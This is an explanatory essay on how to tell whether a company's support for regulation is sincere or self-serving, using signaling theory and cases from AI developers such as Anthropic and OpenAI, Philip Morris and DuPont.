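# Judging Whether a Company's Support for Regulation Is Sincere: Actions That Are Hard to Fake, and the Record of AI Developers

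## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Companies usually resist new rules on their own business, but sometimes a company asks for them or endorses a bill that would bind it. In artificial intelligence, the most important requests come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A legislator, journalist or voter who hears one of them ask for a law has to decide how seriously to take the request.

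A company's support for a rule is sincere if it backs the rule because it would benefit the public, and would back it even at a net loss to itself. The support is self-serving if the company backs the rule only because it expects to gain from the rule or from being seen to back it.

Few companies have purely public-spirited or purely self-interested motives. Founders, safety researchers, lobbyists and shareholders can want the same bill for different reasons. A rule can also both protect the public and make the company money. A developer that already spends heavily on safety testing loses little from a law that makes everyone test, and its staff may correctly believe that the law would prevent harm. So profiting from a rule does not prove that a company's support is fake. The motives conflict only when the rule would cost the company more than it brings in, which is why the definition of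 sincerity depends on a net loss.

Both sincere and self-serving companies can back good laws or bad ones. Motive matters mostly because supporters help write the details, and a company that wants a bill for its own gain has reason to shape the details to serve that gain and to drop its support once the gain disappears.

### How a company gains from a rule

The best-known account of self-serving support for regulation is the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. Surprisingly, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules under review, and some feared that Yandle and his fellow economists would succeed in getting rid of them.

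Yandle's explanation is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who gained customers when legal sellers closed, supported them too. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. The two groups don't need to coordinate or even like each other, because the moral campaign gives politicians a public reason to pass a law that also profits the bootleggers.

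In AI, the Baptists are the researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe. A developer could be a bootlegger, a Baptist or some of each, and we can't tell which from the theory alone. Yandle noted in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that scholars had used the theory to explain things as diverse as antitrust and NAFTA. Because it fits so many rules, it gives us reason to check a supporter's motives but is weak evidence of what those motives are.

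A company that asks for regulation usually has to obey it, unlike the bootleggers, who were outside the Sunday law. It can still gain if the rule burdens competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Yandle's oldest example is the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match London's dimensions, so only weavers elsewhere had to change their cloth.

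A company's size can have the same effect. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs every developer $5 million. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, and 10 percent for one with $50 million. The larger company might consider the audit worth the cost if it drove the smaller one out of business. An exemption for small companies prevents this, but it doesn't help a rival just above the threshold.

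A company may also support a rule because it expects some rule to pass anyway and can soften it by supporting it. This is called strategic accommodation. Many drug companies backed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance reform of 2010, in exchange for concessions. According to David Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, many of them appear not to have wanted the Act even with the concessions. They expected to do better by bargaining than by fighting. An AI developer might likewise back a mild bill to forestall a harsh one. It might also back a federal bill for the sake of preemption, in which a federal law removes the states' power to make or enforce their own rules on a matter.

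A company may also support regulation for the sake of its reputation. Being known for wanting regulation may help it win cautious customers, recruit staff who worry about the technology, and get a hearing from officials. Broockman lists access as a separate motive, with political actors voicing support for things they do not want in order to gain a place in the negotiation. Unlike the other gains, a reputation does not depend on the bill becoming law. The company may even do best if the bill fails, because it keeps the credit and never has to comply.

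### The dispute over what business wants

Political scientists have argued since the early 2000s over how to interpret business support for the American welfare state, and readers of an AI company's endorsement of regulation face the same difficulty. What an actor asks for depends on both what it wants and what it thinks it can get. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, called this the problem of preferences.

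They imagine six policies in a row, from actor A's favorite to actor B's. Suppose Congress is considering only two policies, both from B's half of the row. A will campaign for the one closer to its own favorite, and may well win. Someone who saw only that contest would conclude that A wanted the policy and had the power to get it, even though A would have preferred any of the three policies in its own half.

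Hacker and Pierson's main case is the Social Security Act of 1935, which set up compulsory old-age and unemployment insurance. A handful of businessmen helped shape the Act, and some historians have credited business with the result. Hacker and Pierson reply that most employers strongly opposed it, and that many of the few who supported it feared something worse. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who sat on an advisory council for the legislation, estimated that about five percent of employers supported anything of the kind.

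Support that comes after a law has passed is even harder to interpret. Most business representatives in Wisconsin opposed the state's unemployment insurance bill. After it passed in a form that addressed their strongest objections, employers became enthusiastic about it because neighboring states were considering more expensive plans.

Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale, thinks this reading discounts employers' support too much. He argues that large employers that already paid for pensions and benefits wanted the government to take over the cost so that they could compete better with smaller firms that paid for none. Swenson also pointed out that employers had expressed support in private communications and meetings, where they had less to gain from posing for the public.

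Broockman examined the question through the case of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans that Congress passed in 1965. By 1960 its opponents could see that some version would eventually pass, so the American Medical Association and business groups backed a modest, state-run program for the poor, hoping to prevent the larger one. That failed, and after Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964 made Medicare close to certain, the Association drafted another alternative and spent nearly $1 million advertising it, while the Republican congressman John Byrnes offered a voluntary insurance plan. Broockman reads these proposals as attempts to split the coalition behind Medicare. Then Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee in charge, unexpectedly combined all three plans in one bill. The opponents' alternatives, which they may not have sincerely supported, became Medicaid and what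 is now Medicare Part B, two of the largest social programs in the country.

Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, answered that much of the business support was genuine, and that scholars had mistaken the official positions of national associations for the opinions of companies. He and Broockman also disagree about a February 1965 letter in which M. E. Feary told Byrnes that industry could strongly support his plan. Broockman treats Feary as a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers and the letter as deeply misleading evidence of what the Association wanted. Swenson denies that Feary was giving the Association's official position. Swenson also objects that accommodation requires fear of a worse alternative, and that nobody was considering one. That objection seems too quick, since anyone who preferred Byrnes's voluntary plan would have seen the administration's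 compulsory one as worse.

Walter Korpi's *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (2006) mostly supports the skeptics on the wider record. It finds that employers often fought the growth of the welfare state, consented to it under specific conditions, and very rarely led it. But specialists still disagree about Medicare, even with opened archives and half a century of hindsight, so we shouldn't expect to learn an AI company's motives from a press release.

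In this literature, a company's preference is genuine if the company would rather have the law than not, whatever its reason. Swenson's employers preferred the law because it saved them money, so their support was genuine but also self-serving by the definitions above. Showing that a company truly wants a bill rules out strategic accommodation, but it does not show whether the company wants the bill for the public's benefit or its own financial benefit.

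### Why an endorsement is cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is as easy to make if it is false as if it is true. A public endorsement of a bill is close to cheap talk. A letter to a committee chair takes little time to write and commits the company to nothing if the bill changes or dies. A self-serving company can also write the same letter as a sincere one.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving, and suppose eight in ten companies of either kind would endorse a popular bill. If the company endorses the bill, the odds are still even. The endorsement would be evidence of sincerity only if self-serving companies endorsed less often than sincere ones, which they have no reason to do unless endorsing hurts them more than it helps. An action with that property is called a costly signal. Some endorsements do hurt a company,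 because they anger investors or a government that opposes the bill. These are somewhat stronger evidence, provided that a self-serving company would not expect the benefits to make up for the harm.

Opposition can also mislead. Broockman notes that an actor may withhold support for a bill it likes in order to win further concessions, as liberal Democrats did when they threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act unless it included a public insurance option. So a company that complains about a bill is not necessarily hurt by it.

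Broockman's remedy, restated in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences* (2019), is to track how an actor's stated position changes over time, between audiences, and as its circumstances change. Support that a company voiced when a bill seemed to have no chance of passing, and repeated in private, is stronger evidence of sincerity than support that first appeared in the week the votes came in.

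### The capture charge against Anthropic

*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that on October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks said the company was chiefly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Strictly, regulatory capture means that an industry has gained control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Sacks's accusation was closer to raising rivals' costs through regulation, with warnings about AI as the moral justification.

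Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that damaging them would make no sense. He said the company preferred a single federal standard and had backed a California bill, SB 53, because Congress was too slow. The bill was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

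The exemption is a decent answer to the claim about startups, and anyone can check it in the text of the law. But Anthropic might still gain an advantage over competitors above the $500 million threshold, or improve its reputation.

Amodei faced the same suspicion in July 2026, over whether he wanted a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He said that shielding AI companies from competition "has never been my goal" (Quartz, 2026). He instead proposed measures including tighter controls on advanced chips bound for authoritarian governments and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. These two measures have a security rationale but would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Anthropic might have proposed them out of either sincere concern or self-interest.

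In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks cohosts, and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones, and that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see capture in all regulation. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", with models held up for approval while China did not face the same constraints. Jeremy Kahn (2026) took Amodei's side on this in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He argued that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety and labor rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

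The standard answer to the capture charge is that it works equally well against any rule that any company supports, so it serves to stop regulation in general. This answer has some force. A person who opposed all regulation of AI would accuse Anthropic of capture whether or not Anthropic was sincere, so the accusation, like a company's statement of support, is poor evidence of the company's motives. But Kahn's restaurant example bears on whether safety rules are worth having, and someone can accept it completely and still wonder about Anthropic's motives.

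### The laws and bills

Arguments about AI developers' sincerity keep returning to the same few measures. Four come from the states:

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.
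- New York's RAISE Act, as amended, shares its definitions, thresholds and structure with SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. The audit duty begins in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

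Three are federal proposals, and none was law as of December 4, 2026. The news site Transformer compared their versions that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan House bill for uniform national standards on transparency, audits and incident reporting, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported; Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.
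- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

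## What makes support for regulation hard to fake

Because a public endorsement commits a company to almost nothing, an observer who wants to know the company's motives needs to look for an action that only a sincere company would take. The economist Michael Spence worked out when such actions exist in hiring, and his reasoning also applies to companies that ask for regulation.

### Spence's condition

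An employer can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has reason to claim to be excellent. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) argues that the employer can learn from an applicant's education only if productive applicants need less effort or money to get it than unproductive ones do. If everyone needed the same effort and money, everyone would get the same amount of education, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

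In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level raises an applicant's pay by 1, so it is worthwhile for the more productive applicants if *y*\* is less than 2, but not for the less productive ones if *y*\* is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education in this model makes nobody better at the job.

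The sorting can be wasteful. If half the applicants were of each kind and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone 1.5. With signaling, the less productive applicants earn 1, and the productive ones earn 2 but keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. A legislator who wants proof of a company's sincerity should therefore look for actions that are useful in themselves, rather than sacrifices for their own sake.

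For a company that supports a rule, Spence's condition becomes:

*net cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < net cost to a self-serving company*

The benefit of being believed is what a reputation for sincerity is worth to the company. The net cost is what the company gives up, minus the value it places on anything else it gets in return. Costs differ among applicants in Spence's job market because their abilities differ, while net costs differ among companies because a sincere company, unlike a self-serving one, counts the public's protection as something it gets in return.

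### A worked example

Suppose being believed is worth $100 million to a company, and a rule that would cost the company $300 million will pass only if the company supports it. A sincere company that values the rule's public benefit at $250 million will support it, because its net cost of $50 million is less than the $100 million it gains by being believed. A self-serving company places no value on the public benefit, so it would pay $300 million to gain $100 million, and it stays silent. Observers can therefore tell which kind of company they are dealing with by whether it supports the rule.

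Now suppose the company donates $20 million to a cause that neither kind of company cares about. Both kinds would pay that much to be believed, so the donation doesn't show which kind the company is. The table compares the donation with decisive support for cheaper and more expensive rules, with the public benefit held at $250 million.

| Action | Net cost to a sincere company | Net cost to a self-serving company | Who acts |
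|---|---|---|---|
| Donating $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | Both |
| Supporting a rule that costs $80 million | None (it gains $170 million) | $80 million | Both |
| Supporting a rule that costs $300 million | $50 million | $300 million | Only the sincere company |
| Supporting a rule that costs $400 million | $150 million | $400 million | Neither |

With these numbers, support distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one only if the rule costs between $100 million and $350 million. An insincere company can afford to fake support for a cheaper rule. If the rule costs more than $350 million, even a sincere company won't support it, so refusing to back such a rule is not evidence of bad faith.

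How hard an endorsement is to fake depends on how much the exact text would burden the company. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic could say they had endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI safety, but they had endorsed different versions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's version required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version did neither. A self-serving company would find OpenAI's version easier to endorse, although we can't tell from that alone why either company chose as it did.

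Real companies won't separate as neatly as the ones in the table, because some will misjudge the cost and some will have mixed motives. Suppose half of all companies are sincere, every sincere company takes a certain action, and one in five self-serving companies takes it too. The probability that a company taking the action is sincere is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. That is much better than the 50 percent we would have after an endorsement, but about one in six of the companies that act would still be self-serving.

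The benefit of being believed is also hard to estimate. Spence assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. But AI developers return to legislatures every session, so a company that convinces lawmakers once may benefit on many later bills. That makes faking more tempting, but it also gives the company more to lose if lawmakers catch it.

### The discount for influence

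In the example, the company's support decided whether the rule passed, but one company seldom has that much power. Suppose instead that its support raises the chance of enactment by 5 percentage points. The self-serving company's expected cost is then 5 percent of $300 million, or $15 million. Being believed is still worth $100 million, so it endorses the rule. The sincere company also endorses it, at an expected net cost of $2.5 million, so endorsement no longer shows which company is sincere.

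A self-serving company stays silent only if the cost of the rule, multiplied by the amount its support would raise the rule's chance of passing, exceeds the benefit of being believed. For the $300 million rule, the company's support would have to raise the chance by more than 33 points. If the rule cost $3 billion, a 5-point increase would be enough, since the expected cost would be $150 million. But the sincere company would then support the rule only if it valued the public benefit at more than $1 billion.

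Endorsing a bill that is sure to fail, or sure to pass, is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, however strict the bill is. This complicates Broockman's method of looking at when support first appeared. A company that backed a bill when the bill had no chance of passing was probably not engaged in strategic accommodation, but it may still have wanted the credit. That motive is a less likely explanation if the company also voiced its support in private, where there was less credit to win.

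A company could add a cost that doesn't depend on the bill, for instance by endorsing it when the government will cancel a contract in response. But losing a $150 million contract would deter the sincere company as well as the self-serving one, because at 5 points of influence the sincere company expects its endorsement to produce only $12.5 million of public benefit. A company that endorsed the bill anyway would have to care about something else, such as keeping its word or setting an example.

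An action better distinguishes sincere companies from self-serving ones if it protects the public whether or not the bill passes. Suppose outside audits of a company's models cost $120 million, and a sincere company values the added safety at $40 million while a self-serving one places no value on it. The net cost is then $80 million for the sincere company and $120 million for the self-serving one. If being believed is worth $100 million to either company, only the sincere one gains by paying for the audits. This holds however much influence the company has over legislators.

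### Four kinds of costly signal

Governments often need to convince a rival that they would fight, but a government that wouldn't fight has every reason to say that it would. Researchers in international relations have therefore studied how governments can make such messages credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public threat that their own citizens would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to apply in every real case.

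*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of signal by whether the sender bears the burden now or later, and whether the sender's later conduct can change that burden.

Sunk costs are costs the sender bears now and can't recover. A developer that stops training a model for two weeks loses that time whatever it does next. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign. OpenAI did lose training time, but several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and a self-serving company might also have thought the loss worthwhile if the pause reassured those who remained.

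A tied-hands signal penalizes the sender only if it later goes back on its word. For example, a developer could sign a contract to pay a state $300 million if it ever lobbied to weaken a bill it had endorsed. A public promise is a looser version, in which the penalty is embarrassment. The signal is weaker when the company can release itself from the commitment than when only someone else can. Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause development under certain conditions, but the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

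Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens. In Quek's example of a nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost. A developer might commit to paying for a yearly outside audit for ten years. If it can quietly stop after the second year, observers should count only the payments they expect it to make. So, as Quek points out, a promise of instalments may need tied hands to support it, such as a contract with the auditor that is expensive to break.

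The sender bears reducible costs up front but can recover some or all of them by following through. Someone who packs a suitcase during a quarrel makes the threat to leave more believable, because leaving is now easier. Similarly, a developer that builds a large testing laboratory before any law requires one may have wasted the money if the law fails, but would have needed the laboratory anyway if it passes.

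Most real signals combine these kinds. A developer that opens a testing laboratory also has to staff it each year, and may have promised publicly to keep it open.

Quek tested how people respond to each kind in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory and attached a cost to its threat of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when the cost was low.

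These experiments measured what people believed about imaginary countries, and people can believe a bluff. They also concerned whether a sender would do what it said, while an observer of a company also needs to know why the company would do it. A testing laboratory is good evidence that a developer expects or wants a testing law, but much weaker evidence that it wants the law for the public's sake, because a developer that hoped to burden its unprepared rivals would build the same laboratory. If voters judge companies as Quek's participants judged countries, they may be most easily persuaded by a kind of cost that suits a self-serving company.

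### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introduced the four kinds to AI policy. Toner, a co-author, was still on OpenAI's board when it was published. It suggested AI examples of each kind, including public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), sustained verification of AI systems (instalment costs) and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs).

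The CSET paper also compared OpenAI and Anthropic. Alongside GPT-4, OpenAI had published a system card, which describes a model's risks and the company's tests of it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper gave more credit to Anthropic's delay, which it said showed a willingness to avoid the corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off. It classed the revenue that Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost.

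Spence's condition supports part of this judgment. A system card is cheap compared with training a model, and a self-serving company would publish one if it impressed customers, unless it had to disclose something damaging. Holding back a product costs more than publishing a system card, and that cost has probably grown. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, so every week of delay is costly (quoted in Willison, 2026).

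But CSET defined costly signals by what a sender would lose by backing down, and didn't require that the action be too damaging for a self-serving sender to take. Anthropic's delay is less convincing by that stricter test. In 2022 nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would be, so Anthropic may not have expected to give up much. A self-serving company might also have waited to finish its product, or to build a reputation that would attract safety-minded researchers and investors. Anthropic has since gained some of that reputation, because Amodei has made the decision part of the company's story. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see costs differently from governments. A company can also be careful with its own product while opposing any law that would require it to be.

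Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the paper was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Futurism described an email in which Altman reprimanded Toner, a board member, saying that the paper had put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Signaling theory suggests he was right that such criticism carries weight. Readers take it more seriously than a competitor's because board members usually have something to lose by criticizing their own company.

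### Sacrifice is a poor guide

A company doesn't necessarily deserve more trust because it visibly suffers more for its position. Amotz Zahavi made a similar inference about animals in 1975, when he proposed that features such as the peacock's tail are honest signs of a male's quality because they are a burden. This idea became known as the Handicap Principle. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the idea is wrong and that biologists accepted it after misreading the model that seemed to confirm it. In that model, which Alan Grafen published in 1990, signals are honest because the same increase in display would harm a weak male more than a strong one, not because of the total burden on the strong male.

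*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives the general mathematical form of the costs that keep a signaler honest. The cost to an honest signaler is a separate term, which can take any value. It can be zero, or even negative, in which case the honest signaler benefits from sending the signal. Honesty depends on what the signaler would lose by sending a signal that doesn't fit its condition.

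A guarantee works this way among people. The maker of a reliable washing machine can offer free repairs for ten years and pay almost nothing, while the maker of a bad one would go broke. The contract in which a developer forfeits $300 million for lobbying against a bill is similar. A sincere company that doesn't intend to lobby against the bill might never pay anything, but its signature would still be better evidence than the $20 million donation. Conversely, if being believed were worth $500 million, a self-serving company would willingly give up $150 million in public, so even that large, visible loss would not be evidence of its motives.

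### When a real cost is an investment

A company may also bear a real cost because it expects to earn the money back from the rule. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, explains why a firm might voluntarily exceed legal standards to bring on stricter ones. In the model, two firms can use either a dirty technology or a more expensive clean one, and one firm is better at using the clean one. The government would require clean production if it knew that compliance was cheap, but it starts out pessimistic about the cost. The better firm switches early, at a loss, to convince the government that the rule is affordable. The government then imposes the rule on both firms, which hurts the rival more.

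The early switch pays if

*z* × *δ* × (extra profit under the rule) > profit lost beforehand,

where *z* is the chance that the government responds by regulating, and *δ* is the weight of the later period, which grows with its length. The first term is the discount for influence again, this time applied to a gain. A self-serving company that would profit from a rule has more reason to support it the more its support matters.

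In one of Denicolò's numerical cases, the clean technology raises the rival's costs three times as much as the leader's. On those figures, the leader gives up about 44 percent of its profit by switching early. Once the rule applies to both firms, the leader earns about 27 percent more than with no rule, and the rival's profit falls by about 86 percent. If the government is sure to respond, the leader gains overall as long as the later period counts at least 1.65 times as much as the first.

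In this model, the leader's sacrifice can be an honest signal that compliance is cheap, but the firm's motive for wanting the rule is always profit. Sometimes even a firm with high compliance costs makes the switch, and the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

Denicolò calls the conditions for this restrictive. The leader must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise, the government must be undecided in the right way, and the firm must care enough about future profits. He points to two cases that seem to fit. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base new standards on it, which the oil industry's association strongly opposed. A study he cites found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. DuPont left an industry alliance in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits on CFCs.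 It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the limits came in. Both rules may well have been good for the public, but neither company's support shows that it would have accepted a net loss.

A company can gain from regulation even if its rivals don't lose. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it and shares the profit. In this model, weak rules can make the technology less safe. But in some cases, holding both developers to a minimum safety standard slightly above what they would choose on their own leaves both better off and the technology safer. A developer in that position would be sensible to ask for the rule, and legislators might be sensible to pass it, but the request would not be a sacrifice.

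### A checklist for any proposed signal

1. What exactly did the company do or endorse? Use the bill's text and date, since a later version may cost the company much less.
2. What would the action cost a company that cared only about itself? Subtract whatever it would gain from the rule, including business taken from rivals.
3. What is being believed worth to the company at that moment? If it is worth more than the answer to question 2, a self-serving company would do the same thing.
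4. How much did the action change the rule's chance of passing? Multiply the costs and gains that depend on the rule by that change.
5. Can the company get its money back, stop paying or withdraw its promise? If so, count only what it stands to lose.
6. Would a sincere company in the same position have been able to afford the action? If not, failing to take it is no evidence against the company.

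## Working out what the company gains from the rule

Backing a rule is a sacrifice only if the rule would leave the company worse off. To judge whether a company's support is sincere, an observer therefore first has to estimate its stake in the rule, which is its expected profit if the rule passes minus its expected profit if the rule fails. If the stake is positive, a self-serving company would also back the rule. If it is negative, Spence's condition should use the size of the loss, after the discount for influence.

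Outsiders can't see a company's forecasts, but they can often work out whether the stake is positive, and roughly how large it is, by asking four questions in this order:

1. Whom does the rule cover, and whom does it exempt?
2. How does the company's cost of complying compare with its rivals' costs?
3. Does the rule only write down what the company already does?
4. What would happen without the rule?

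What a company gains from a rule depends on what would have happened without it, which may be a different rule rather than no rule at all. Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, writes that American railroads first resisted federal regulation in the late nineteenth century, then decided it was inevitable and worked to shape the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Even if that law hurt the railroads, they may have expected a law written by angry farmers to hurt them more.

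### The stake in numbers

Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on the rule, while one with $500 million would spend 2 percent. Suppose the smaller company gives up its frontier models rather than pay, and the larger one picks up $50 million of those sales at a 30 percent profit margin. The larger company gains $15 million, pays $10 million, and comes out $5 million ahead.

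An exemption for companies with revenue of up to $500 million removes this gain. The small rival pays nothing and stays in business, so the large company loses $10 million.

Now suppose the large company already spends $8 million a year on the work the rule requires, so its extra cost is only $2 million. Also suppose that if the rule fails, there is an even chance that a stricter one will pass and cost the company an extra $40 million a year. If the milder rule would prevent that, it saves the company $20 million a year on average.

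| Facts taken into account | The large company's yearly stake |
|---|---|
| Everyone pays, and a small rival leaves the market | Gain of $5 million |
| Small companies are exempt | Loss of $10 million |
| The company also does most of the work already | Loss of $2 million |
| A stricter rule might also pass otherwise | Gain of $18 million |

An observer who knew only about the exemption would wrongly conclude that the company is giving up $10 million. Even a real loss of $10 million would be weak evidence of sincerity from a company this large, because a reputation for sincerity could easily be worth more.

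### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

In June 2009, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the bill, although it had earlier fought the FDA all the way to the Supreme Court over the agency's attempt to regulate tobacco. Barker dates the company's change of position to February 2000. The change confused even people in the industry, and in 2002 a veteran lobbyist for a competitor called the company's positions "nuts".

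By 2009, competitors were explaining Philip Morris's support for the bill by saying that tight limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win smokers away from already famous brands. Philip Morris had about half the US market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which opposed the bill, had about 38 percent between them. CBS News reported that Lorillard called the bill "the Marlboro Monopoly Act". A Philip Morris spokesperson said the bill would create a framework for developing less harmful products.

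The exemptions also helped the market leader. New tobacco products would generally need FDA approval, but Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) point out in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that the law exempted everything on sale by February 15, 2007. It banned most flavorings but not menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the menthol exemption was widely seen as a concession made to win Philip Morris's support. In a 1998 settlement with the states, the major companies had already accepted several of the law's restrictions on marketing to young people.

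The alternative to the bill had also changed. Lawmakers negotiated the bill's basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and Glantz and colleagues argue that after the 2008 election, health advocates could have won a stronger law. If so, Philip Morris was protecting itself by supporting the old compromise. Internal documents also suggest that the company was protecting itself. In 1996 it began an 11-year plan to restore its reputation, and a 1998 legal paper described regulation that would make the government responsible for keeping smokers informed about the inherent risks.

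Philip Morris did not get everything it wanted. The industry had long insisted that the FDA must not be able to make cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers. The bill left that possible, but it stopped the agency from banning cigarettes or removing all their nicotine. Leading health groups supported the bill, and they may have been right to. But a self-serving market leader had plenty of reasons to support it too, so Philip Morris's support is little evidence of a change of heart.

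The company's public statements were even less reliable. Barker reports that it publicly criticized two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's support for limits on CFCs, one of Denicolò's examples, shows how a company can come to gain from restricting its own product. CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Then American consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in aerosols. That left producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade the price of CFCs rose no faster than inflation.

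DuPont's scientists had identified substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all of them were either too toxic or too expensive. The substitutes DuPont eventually developed were projected to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. Customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs remained available, so the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. The substitutes would have a market only if governments limited CFCs.

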